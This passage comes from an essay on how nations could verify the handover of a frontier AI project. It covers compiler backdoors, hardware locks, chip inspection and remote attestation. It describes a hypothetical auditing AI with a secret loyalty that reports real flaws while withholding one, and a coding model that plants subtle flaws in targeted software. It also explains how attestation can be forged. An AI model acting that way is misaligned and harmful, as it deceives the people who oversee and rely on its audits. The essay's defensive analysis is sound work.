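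Test builds show only that a package comes out the same when the testers compile it twice, so they can't reveal whether somebody tampered with the packages that Debian distributes. To find a compromised build machine, someone has to recreate the file that users download, as Reproducible Builds stressed in its May report. Debian now does this too, and the success rate was above 98% on every type of processor around the time of the announcement, according to Borisov in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. The verifier should likewise insist that the rebuilt file match the one going into the data centre.

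Much other software is far less reproducible than Debian, including the Python packages that AI developers use heavily. In a study of 12,180 popular Python releases, summarised by Reproducible Builds, two automatic rebuilding tools produced an identical file in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. When the researchers ignored differences they judged harmless, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source counted as matching the published packages. That compromise is sensible for most software, but for the release program it would leave a category of differences that nobody investigates, so the founders should demand identical files.

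A program that was once reproducible may not stay so. The same summary covers a study of 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. The researchers could still compile 83% of them, and 94% of those still matched, so about 78% passed overall. The main cause of failure was that a required component was no longer available. The handover might be years away, and a recipient who wants to repeat the check then will need the original compiler, libraries and settings. Each founder should store a complete copy of these from the start.

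### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Independent builds are no protection if everyone uses the same dishonest compiler, because all of them will get the same altered program and the hashes will match. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how far this could go in his Turing Award lecture. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack on a compiler written in the language that it compiles, which is common practice. He built it up in three stages:

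1. **A program that reproduces itself.** Thompson showed a program that prints a complete copy of its own source. It can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies as well.
2. **A compiler that remembers.** To teach a compiler a new symbol, a programmer first writes the symbol's numerical code into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. The compiled version now contains the number and passes it on to each new version, although the number no longer appears in the source.
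3. **The backdoor.** Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. He then added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted both alterations, using the self-reproducing trick. He compiled this version once, installed it, and removed every sign of the change from the source.

Anyone who reads the source code of the login program or the compiler now finds nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help, because the compromised version does the recompiling. A compromised compiler could likewise recognise the release program and make it accept a second public key belonging to the project, and no review of the source code would reveal the extra key.

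Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not write entirely yourself. There is a less drastic answer, which Henry Spencer suggested in a short post in 1998 and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, turned into a tested method with a formal proof. The idea is to bring in a second compiler with a different origin. Let A be the compiler under suspicion, S its source code, and T the second compiler. In the simplest case, where the developers say that A compiled itself from S, the verifier takes these steps:

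1. Compile S with A, to check that A reproduces itself exactly. If it does not, some setting is missing or the developers' account is wrong.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B will usually contain different instructions, because different compilers made them. But if neither has been tampered with, both carry out the procedure that S describes, so they should turn the same input into the same output. A produces a copy of itself when it compiles S, so B should produce a copy of A too. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not, then neither B nor C contains it, so C does not match A.

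The method fails if T contains the same backdoor as A. B then inherits it from T, C inherits it from B, and C matches the compromised A. A different backdoor in T doesn't help the attacker, because it produces a mismatch if it affects the result. T can be slow, fail at other tasks or contain unrelated malicious code, as long as it compiles S correctly and has no hidden behaviour that changes the outcome.

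This gives the verifier an unusual advantage, because the attacker has to compromise every compiler the verifier might choose, in advance and with exactly the same effect. The verifier can pick a compiler late, keep the choice secret or write a new one. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which compiles much of the world's free software, and a small one that researchers had deliberately compromised. The comparison exposed the code inserted in the compromised compiler.

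The nine founders are well placed to do this if their compilers are independent. If all nine governments download the same version of GCC, they have only one compiler between them. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also have a long-standing agreement to share intelligence, so matching results from those five would be weaker evidence than matching results from the United States, Japan and Germany. A match shows only that the compiler does what its source describes. Someone still has to read that source, and the computers used for the test must not have been tampered with.

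### AI makes review cheaper

These checks used to take too much work for anything but small programs, and AI is changing that. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program to meet each one, with a machine-checked proof that it did. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but only 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Most of these programs were far smaller than seL4, but the results are more than a year old and current models are much stronger. If proofs keep getting easier to produce, the founders could reasonably require one for the whole release program. Most of the human work would then be writing and reading the specification.

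AI can search for flaws in code that has no proof. The most careful public assessment of this is by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April so that they could secure their software. The review separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. The model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at writing exploits, but its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. However, Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

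A test on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, supports the same conclusion. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools at finding problems. Even so, he and the internet company Cloudflare both noted that it raised few false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

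Fewer false alarms could save a verifier a lot of money. Suppose that the release program and its libraries contain 100 real flaws, and that a human expert needs four hours to check each AI report. If 80% of the reports are false alarms, the expert must check 500 reports to confirm all 100 flaws, which takes 2,000 hours. If only 20% are false alarms, the expert must check 125, which takes 500 hours. A report that includes a working exploit saves even more time, and lets the recipients demonstrate the flaw to the project.

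Cheaper searching helps most against accidental flaws. A project that planted an override could run every public scanner on its code beforehand and rewrite the code until none of them flagged it. The verifier should therefore use some tools that the project does not have, or choose them after the project has submitted its final source. The smart-contract scanners looked mainly for familiar errors, so the verifier should instead give the AI the founders' claim and ask it to find any sequence of events that would make it false.

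### When the best auditor belongs to the project

A project far ahead in AI will probably have the best model for auditing code, and may let the verifier use it for free. Shulman described a milder version of this conflict of interest in his interview with 80,000 Hours. If someone asked ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommended rules that favoured the company, they would have reason to doubt the advice. An auditing model with a secret loyalty could gain the verifier's trust by reporting hundreds of real flaws while leaving out a single one.

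The model that audits the code may also have written it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding model that adds security flaws only when it recognises American software. The flaws are subtle, such as errors in how login checks handle rare cases, and few enough to look like ordinary mistakes. If the project used such a model to write the release program and the verifier used the same model to audit it, the model could plant an override and then fail to report it. This resembles Thompson's attack, with one model both writing and auditing the code.

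The verifier can still use the project's model for work that others can check. If the model reports a flaw, the verifier can run the exploit. If it writes a proof, an independent proof checker can test it, as long as the verifier also checks that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions. But if the model reports no flaws, the verifier has nothing to check and should give that result very little weight.

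Planting known flaws in a copy of the code and counting how many the model finds is a useful test of its skill, but a poor way to check its loyalty. A model that finds 98 out of 100 planted flaws may still ignore the one function that the project wants to protect.

Other AI models offer better protection, even if they are weaker. Epoch AI cites a report by the security company AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but the result suggests that the founders would not be helpless without the project's model. They could divide the code into small pieces and, on their own computers, have models from several developers examine each one.

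As with compilers, the models' independence matters more than how many there are. If three models each have a 30% chance of missing an override, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they were trained on the same data, or one was trained on another's answers, the chance could be close to 30%. Audits are also harder to compare than compiled programs. Two honest auditors will write different reports, so a disagreement does not reveal a dishonest auditor the way a mismatched hash would. Somebody has to investigate each disagreement, and the verifier should save most of its human experts' time for the code that can stop or delay the transfer. In a well-designed release program, that code should be short enough for a few people to read in full.

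## Checking the chips and physical locks

The seL4 proof assumed that the chip matched its manual, and the other checks on the release program rely on the same assumption. The recipients need evidence that it holds, especially for the hardware locks, which must stop the project from using the AI after handover day even if its leaders change their minds.

### How a lock on an AI chip would work

The most detailed public designs are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding two parts to each AI chip. A guarantee processor, a small separate computer, checks the chip's work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure, a sealed case around the chip and processor, detects or resists tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the same design,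 places the guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything outside it, so that all data and instructions pass through the processor. The founders would then need to trust much less of the AI chip.

In the running example, the lock could work like this:

1. The founders load the guarantee processor with the handover date, the project's public key and the successor body's public key.
2. Before that date, the processor passes work to the AI chip only if the project has signed it.
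3. Once its clock reaches the date and it has a signed ruling that the treaty's conditions hold, the processor stops accepting the project's signature and starts accepting the successor's.
4. The processor installs new rules only if six of the nine founders have signed them.
5. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its keys or permanently disables the AI chip.

Designers face a difficult choice between a lock that reveals tampering and one that disables the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaty hardware should aim to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do, because no device is completely tamper-proof. That is enough if the other parties can punish a cheat. But a broken seal would not deter a project that had decided to keep control openly, so for promises about future use Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure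 to disable the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. In a handover, anyone who controls the building could then block the transfer by drilling into every enclosure and destroying the chips. The founders would have to treat that power like the kill switches, and keep enough spare chips out of the project's reach.

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures now available. In April 2025, only four products held the top rating in the main US certification scheme for such devices, though nobody had publicly broken any of them.

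The founders would also have to start early. Petrie and Aarne estimated that, from when a manufacturer began work, chips with built-in locks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI. Replacing the network card, through which an AI chip exchanges data with the rest of the data centre, could be quicker because an outside company might be able to do it. Ansari reported in April 2026 that a related device, a tamper-resistant meter that counts an AI chip's calculations, still had no working prototypes.

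### Where a designer or factory could leave a bypass

Some bypasses would be in the design itself. The guarantee processor might accept a second public key, run an undocumented service command, or let the project correct its clock. Data might also be able to reach the AI chip by another route. If the founders publish the design, the recipients' experts can look for all of these with much the same methods they use on software. The update rule needs particular care, because in Petrie and Aarne's design an update could change who must approve later ones. If six founders signed an update that looked routine, it could give the project sole control of the next update.

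Cheaper locks require more trust. Changing the firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's components, could make existing chips stop working unless they regularly received a fresh licence. But the manufacturer must sign the firmware, and auditors would struggle to confirm what a proprietary chip does with it. If a separate company adds the locks after manufacture, someone could divert a few chips before they get one.

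A factory could add a bypass to a chip whose design has none. Most chip designers send a finished layout to another company for manufacture, and an employee there, or someone who intercepts the file, could alter it. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes an alteration that adds no transistors or wires. It changes the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor conducts. The altered circuit looks normal on every wiring layer, and even comparing it with a chip known to be good is unlikely to expose the change. One of the paper's targets was a random number generator based on an Intel design. A weakness there could let whoever planted it predict keys, as with Dual EC.

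In 2016 another team had a factory make a processor containing a tiny malicious analog circuit, which works with gradual changes in voltage and not just ones and zeros. The circuit stayed inactive while the researchers ran a variety of ordinary programs, but a program written to trigger it gained full control of the processor.

Dopant changes are hard to see, but giving them an elaborate trigger is also hard, so ordinary testing is more likely to set them off. A circuit with a rare trigger can pass any realistic test, but a good microscope might show the added circuitry. The verifier therefore needs to both test the chip and inspect it under a microscope.

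### Comparing chips with their design

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by a German-led team (Puschner, Moos and colleagues), measured how well microscopes can reveal differences between a chip and its design. The team examined four chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean finer parts, and leading AI chips are several generations finer still. The team had no tampered chips, so some members changed the design files instead, in ten places per chip, and the others searched for the mismatches without knowing where they were. The searchers removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design. A cell is a small standard block of transistors that usually performs one logical operation.

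They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were among the six swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms, 360 of them on that chip. The false-alarm rate is below 0.04% whether the total number of cells is 3.4 million, as in the team's slides, or 1.5 million, as in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

Photographing each chip took between 23 and 53 hours, for areas of only one or two square millimetres. The 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours for just under one square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that measures 814 square millimetres, and the images would probably be too coarse for its smaller parts. This is a strong reason to put the lock on its own small chip. If each lock chip measured one square millimetre, ten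 microscopes could photograph 300 of them in about six weeks. But at 360 false alarms per chip, people would have to look at 108,000 suspicious cells.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a better comparison method. It found all 40 changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

More seriously, Dorschel and colleagues found that each of the four sets of standard cells contained cells that had different functions but looked identical or nearly so. The 28-nanometre set had five pairs that their method could not tell apart. A skilled attacker could swap these cells deliberately, whereas the earlier team had made its changes at random. To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, two versions of a small processor in which swapping two or three cells let any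 program do things normally reserved for the operating system.

Better microscopes alone would not solve this, because the cells are so alike, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in finer technologies. Designers can avoid it by never using the look-alike cells. An attacker who inserts one would then have to replace a cell that looks different, which makes the swap visible. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The founders should require this exclusion for the lock. Detecting dopant changes would still require a more expensive kind of imaging that is hard to apply evenly across a whole chip.

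The founders could also have experts attack the layout before ordering any chips. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes an exercise in which four competing teams, with 23 chip designers in total, repaired vulnerable layouts while three attackers worked against them.

### Choosing, destroying and guarding the locks

A microscope can show only whether a chip matches its design, so the founders first have to agree on the design. They would publish the complete layout and all sign its hash. Suppose they then order 10,000 locks to fill 9,700 places, because inspection will destroy 300. Once the factory has delivered all of them, the verifier chooses the 300 at random, for example by throwing dice in front of witnesses. If the factory knew in advance which locks the verifier would open, it could make sure that those matched the layout. Laboratories working for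 different founders then take the 300 apart, photograph them and compare the images with the layout.

The other 9,700 go straight into joint custody. Each needs an identity that is hard to copy, and Harack, Trager and colleagues mention a cheap way to provide one in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Inspectors could stick glitter to a chip and photograph the pattern, which would be very hard to reproduce. Seals, cameras and guards from several founders would protect the locks until technicians installed them in front of witnesses. Inspectors would return whenever the project replaced a part. Without this custody, the project could submit sound locks for inspection and install different ones. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently break some Cold War seals, though doing so to a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide.

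If k of the 10,000 locks contain a bypass, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about:

1 − 0.97^k

The chance of examining at least one bad lock is 26% if there are ten and only 3% if there is one. If the microscope catches only 70% of changes, as in the 2023 test at 28 nanometres, the chance of finding a single bad lock falls to about 2%. Examining the other locks doesn't help, because, as Harack and colleagues point out, there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical.

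How much this matters depends on what the project could do with one bad lock. To keep running a large AI after handover day, the project would need many chips it still controlled, and the more it needed, the more likely the sample would be to include one. Stealing the weights might take only one bad lock, if that lock could decrypt the whole model and send out a copy. The founders can reduce this danger by spreading the model over many chips, as large models usually require anyway, so that each lock handles only a small part of it. They should also avoid a single master lock for the whole building.

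Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences that do not depend on sampling. The first is to put guarantee processors from three manufacturers in every lock and follow the majority. If each manufacturer independently had a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two were would be 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The circuit that counts the votes would still need inspection. The second is to use a programmable chip, whose circuit the founders load after delivery. Its regular structure may be easier to check, and the lock's logic is harder for a factory to tamper with if it doesn't know where on the chip that logic will be.

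### What arms control learned about shared equipment

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. They can check whether a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, keeps it inside, and shows only a green or red light. Each side has reason to distrust a device supplied by the other, because the host country must be sure that it does not leak the measurement and the inspector must be sure that it is not rigged to show green.

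The United Kingdom and Norway began working on this together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain's treaty obligations prevented it from sharing weapon secrets, so the barrier had to satisfy a party that could never see the data. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state, Britain supplied the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. Engineers from both countries designed the barrier together and kept it simple. Joint design helped both sides understand how the device should work, but it could not prove that the unit in the room matched the design. To check that, inspectors would still need to choose units at random and take some away to examine.

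In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, physicists who work on nuclear verification, built an information barrier with even simpler hardware, the 6502 processor from 1975, which Apple used in its early computers. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, and they are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Its makers could hardly have planned a backdoor for a treaty decades later.

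This suggests building the lock with the oldest and simplest technology that works, but simple technology may be too slow. A guarantee processor that takes over the work of a modern network card may have to handle 100 gigabytes a second, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the AI chip. Harack and colleagues expect chips simple enough to inspect to perform worse in general. The states could instead build advanced chips jointly, but that might expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's leading chips.

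One compromise would be to let modern hardware handle the data and give an old, slow chip a single task, such as releasing a key that the hardware needs every few minutes. Inspectors could check the old chip thoroughly. They would still have to trust the modern hardware to stop when the key did not arrive.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025 China and Nvidia disputed whether the company's H20 chip had a backdoor, with no agreed way to check. Nvidia had designed the H20, an AI chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain what it called backdoor security risks. The agency said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, and that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia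 replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). A few days later it also denied that they contained kill switches (Sun, 2025, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips*).

Neither side could prove its point with statements like these. The regulator could have proved its claim by shutting down a chip remotely in front of witnesses, but it relied on unnamed experts. Nvidia had the harder task of showing that something did not exist. Even if it had exposed its trade secrets by giving Chinese inspectors all its design files, they would have needed evidence that the chips on sale matched the files. The American proposals also made the accusation more plausible, since a government that openly wants tracking in exported chips might also want a secret version.

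The recipients might suspect that the project could keep a handover lock open, and the project might suspect that the recipients could close it early. The founders should agree in advance what would count as proof of either accusation, such as a repeatable demonstration on a lock from the sealed stock, and who may take a suspect lock apart.

### Keeping each side's computers separate

A 2026 draft proposal by Naci Cankaya avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. The project and the verifier each use their own computers, connected only by light. Data enters and leaves the data centre through optical fibre. A splitter with no electronics sends one copy of the signal to the project's computers and another to the verifier's.

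The verifier's computer inside the building hashes everything that leaves and signs each hash. Because this computer sees sensitive data, it may send out only short messages such as these hashes, and the project checks each message before passing it on. Later, the verifier picks some outputs at random. For each one, the project copies the original input and the model's weights to a sealed room, where both sides' computers repeat the calculation. If the new output's hash matches the recorded one, the project has described that piece of work honestly. Only the verdict leaves the room, and the 3/n rule gives a limit on how much of the remaining work the project could have described falsely.

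Harack and colleagues raise the related possibility of having two or three independently designed systems record the same traffic and alert everyone if their records differ.

In the running example, the verifier could use Cankaya's scheme to check that the project has not swapped the enforcement model after inspection. If another model had produced a ruling, repeating that ruling with the inspected weights would give a different result. The enforcement model will probably make few important rulings, so the verifier could repeat all of them rather than a sample. After the handover, the recipients could use the same equipment to check whether the data centre was still doing work for the project.

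Repeating a calculation would not expose a hidden trigger, because a model that has one will give the same dishonest ruling again. The splitters also cannot detect a spare copy of the weights in another building, or data that leaves by radio or is carried out on a disk, so inspectors would have to search the site and watch the doors. The scheme only detects cheating, so the recipients would still need keys or locks to take control away from a project that had broken the rules.

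Much of the engineering remains to be done. The repeated output has to match the original exactly, but AI chips sometimes add numbers in a different order between runs, and rounding then changes the result slightly. Cankaya designed the scheme mainly for finished models that answer requests. Training is harder to check because many chips work together for long periods without separate inputs and outputs, and repeating part of a training run could occupy the whole data centre. The treaty would also have to settle what happens when the two sides' computers produce different results, perhaps by having a neutral country's machine repeat the calculation. The verifier's computers would be in a building the project controls, so they would need the same seals and cameras as the locks.

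## Confirming remotely what a machine is running

Reviewing and rebuilding the release program shows which program the project should install. The verifier also needs evidence that the machines in the data centre are running it, but cannot inspect every machine in person. Remote attestation provides some of that evidence. A chip signs a record of the software a machine loaded, and anyone can check that record from another country.

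Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrator. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys the administrator never gets. Intel's current version for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each chip can sign statements with a private key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips.

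### One exchange in the running example

Suppose the enforcement program, which runs the enforcement model and issues its rulings, operates in such an environment. The founders have approved one build of the program, with hash P, and one set of model weights, with hash W. A verifier in Tokyo wants to know whether a machine in the project's data centre is using both.

1. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and stores the result where no later software can change it.
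2. The program reads the weights from disk and hashes them. It also creates a new pair of keys for signing its rulings, and keeps the private key inside the isolated environment.
3. The verifier sends a random number N that it has never used before.
4. The program combines N, the hash of the weights and its new public key K into a single hash, D, and passes D to the processor.
5. The processor signs a statement containing the stored program hash, the version of its own built-in software, and D. The machine sends this to Tokyo along with K and the manufacturer's certificate.
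6. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, and rejects any version of the built-in software with known flaws. It then checks that the program hash equals P, and recomputes D from its own N, the approved W and the K it received.

If the project has swapped the program, the stored hash will not equal P. If it has swapped the weights, the two values of D will differ. They will also differ if the project resends an old statement, because it contains an old random number. If no statement arrives, the verifier should count the check as failed.

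The program, not the chip, supplies the hash of the weights. The verifier can rely on it only because the program's own hash matched and somebody read the source code and confirmed that the program hashes the same weights it uses. The key K connects the rulings to the machine that passed the check. The hardware locks should accept a ruling only if the program signed it with the private key that matches K. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposed a similar arrangement for a public agency that uses an AI model to help assess grant applications. Each signed record would cover the model, the scoring rules, the application and the result.

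The founders could also make attestation a condition for using the main AI. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes encrypting a model so that it is unusable until it reaches a machine that has passed the check. In the running example, each founder could withhold its key share until the machine passes.

### What a valid statement proves

A valid statement proves that a chip with a certified key loaded the approved program into an isolated environment, and that the program reported the approved weights after the verifier sent its random number. It does not prove that the program or the model is free of backdoors.

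*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for developers who want to prove that an AI agent's answers pass through a guardrail, a filter that looks for harmful or false content. The guardrail's code is public and runs in an isolated environment. Users can ask for a signed statement that covers the guardrail program and a hash of the question and answer. The researchers simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the statement or the text of the answer, and the check detected the change in all 210 trials.

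But one of the two guardrails they used caught only 54% of unsafe messages. When it missed one, the statement still correctly showed that the guardrail had run. A dishonest developer could also study the public code and practise getting past it. The paper therefore warns developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety. A matching hash doesn't prove that the enforcement model is safe either, because a model with a hidden trigger still matches its approved hash.

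The program can also change after the chip has hashed it. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer's agent stays private and loads later, so the program hash does not cover it. If the agent could run commands inside the environment, it could bypass the guardrail. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a break-in this November that exploited a related weakness. An attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI, which serves AI models from attested machines. NEAR's serving software had a function for updating model weights that could turn incoming data into running code. The company had never set the password meant to protect it, and a second flaw let outside requests through. The machine had loaded the published software, so a hash taken at launch would still have matched. The enforcement program should have no update function, and the founders should restart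 it and check it again before each important ruling.

Attestation also cannot show that the program's inputs are true. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted computer can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it is raining. An attested enforcement program is therefore as vulnerable to delayed or false reports as any other program.

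A statement also covers only the machine that produced it. The project could keep one machine running the approved program for the verifier and do its real work on others. Something like this happened by accident at Phala, another company that sells attested AI services. Miller reports that attackers breached a Phala server running in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection. Finding unattested machines still takes site inspections.

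Finally, the check depends on the manufacturer's honesty. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) lists what users have to trust Intel to do properly, including making the processor, signing its built-in software and running the service that issues certificates. If a manufacturer certified a key that somebody keeps on an ordinary computer, that person could pass the check with signed statements about a machine that does not exist. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so the other eight founders would have to consider whether an American government could secretly order a false certificate.

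### Attestation for AI chips

Large AI models run mostly on accelerators, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, rather than the main processor. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can join the isolated environment. They encrypt data sent to and from the processor and produce their own signed reports, so the verifier checks one report from the Intel or AMD processor and another from the NVIDIA GPU.

Confidential computing no longer slows a machine much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with the protection on and off, on a machine with eight B200 chips. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its speed when answering requests and 10–13% when training a model. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured losses of 13–27% when answering requests on the newer B300, though changing one software setting recovered more than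 half the loss in one type of work. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and neither tested whether the protection withstands an attack. Still, a slowdown of this size is hardly a reason for the project to refuse attestation.

Checking many chips as one system is harder. In the B300 machine, a program outside the isolated environment sets up the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a user could check the processor, the GPUs and whether the connections looked healthy, but not that program or the routes it had set. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's system encrypts traffic between the chips, which limits what a false route could reveal. The project would control the switches in a handover, as the cloud company does in a cloud service. The founders can avoid this gap for the enforcement model by choosing one small enough to run on a single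 GPU.

They could not do that for the main AI. NVIDIA says its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. But the programme of the CC Summit (2026), a conference on the technology, includes an NVIDIA talk that still lists attesting dozens of chips and switches together, as a single system, as a challenge. One rack is also a small part of a modern data centre. A facility NVIDIA is helping to build in Japan will have 27,500 of these GPUs, enough for about 380 racks. At a site like that, the verifier would need a valid answer from every rack, and delivery records to confirm that no rack was missing from the list.

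AI companies have begun to offer attested services, mainly so that customers can send them private data. Apple has offered one since 2024. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that the Canadian company Cohere had added the feature and planned to publish its serving software for auditors. OpenAI began testing its version with a small group of customers on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Anthropic has published a design. Outsiders can hardly verify Google's service, Private AI Compute, because Google has released neither the source code nor the compiled program (*OpenPcc*, 2026). The hash in an attestation is of little use to someone who cannot find out what the hashed program does.

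### Public logs of approved software

Attestation gives the verifier the hash of a program, and the verifier needs a list of acceptable hashes to compare it with. If the project supplied that list privately to each founder, it could give Japan one list and Germany another. Both countries' checks would pass, even though the project was running a different program for each.

A transparency log prevents this. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter them without being noticed. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Each server sends an attestation to the user's device, which checks the server's software against the public log, as Converge Digest explains. The device sends its data only if the software is listed. Apple also publishes the software, along with tools for examining it. This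 year it extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the same requirements apply there, including that an attacker should be unable to target a particular user, for instance by steering that person's requests to a compromised server.

The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole list. Changing any old entry changes the root, which makes the change visible. The operator can also prove that a program is on the list without sending the whole list. For a log with a million entries, the proof takes only about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is about a million.

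In the running example, the locks and the verifiers would accept a program only if it was on the log. To run a different program for Germany, the project would have to add it to the log, where Japan would see it. The project might instead keep two logs and show one to each country, but the logs would have different roots, and the project would have signed both. Japan and Germany could expose the fraud by comparing the root, a short number, once a day, and the two signed roots would prove it to everyone else. If the two countries never compared roots, the log would not protect them.

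It also needs people to review the code carefully. Miller describes a flaw in the encryption of the AI service Venice that could have let an insider read users' answers. Four volunteer reviews of the relevant code, including his own, had missed it. At NEAR AI, outside reviewers noticed in August that some control functions had no password, but they missed the two flaws that the attacker later combined. A log ensures that all nine founders can examine the same program, but at least one of them still has to find the override.

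The software that checks the evidence should allow no exceptions. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app that checks signed evidence from AMD, NVIDIA and the machine's start-up records before it sends anything to a server. If any check fails, the app sends nothing and does not fall back on a less secure method. The acceptable values are built into the app's public source code, so the company cannot change them without publishing a new version. The founders could build the locks' rules in the same way. But if a lock only refused unattested rulings, the project could block the handover by making the attestation fail, so the decision should pass to the founders after a fixed number of failures.

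### When the project owns the building

In 2025 academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the isolated environment on current Intel and AMD processors. The teams connected extra hardware to the machine's memory and recovered secrets from that environment. In some cases these included the keys used to sign attestations, which would let an attacker forge attestations for any software. SecurityWeek quotes one team as saying that its attack also broke attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because it relies on the processor's isolated environment.

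Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) said the latest research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces the attacks to the way the processors encrypt memory. The manufacturers can fix this only by changing the hardware, and Sakurai does not expect a robust fix soon.

This may be a tolerable risk for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about hackers and dishonest employees. The cloud company guards the building and would lose business if anyone tampered with its servers. In a handover, the project is the suspect and also owns the building, so it could take a server apart in private, with expert help and years to practise. Once it had a signing key, it could send the verifier validly signed statements that the approved enforcement program was running while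 a different program issued the rulings.

The chip industry's main remedy is to let verifiers check who controls a machine. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors' unique identity numbers, and the verifier accepts attestations only from processors on the list. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme. Both help against an attacker who pretends that a machine at home belongs to a trusted cloud company. But Sakurai's scheme does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the project signed the certificates, they would show only that the machine belonged to the project, which is the party under suspicion.

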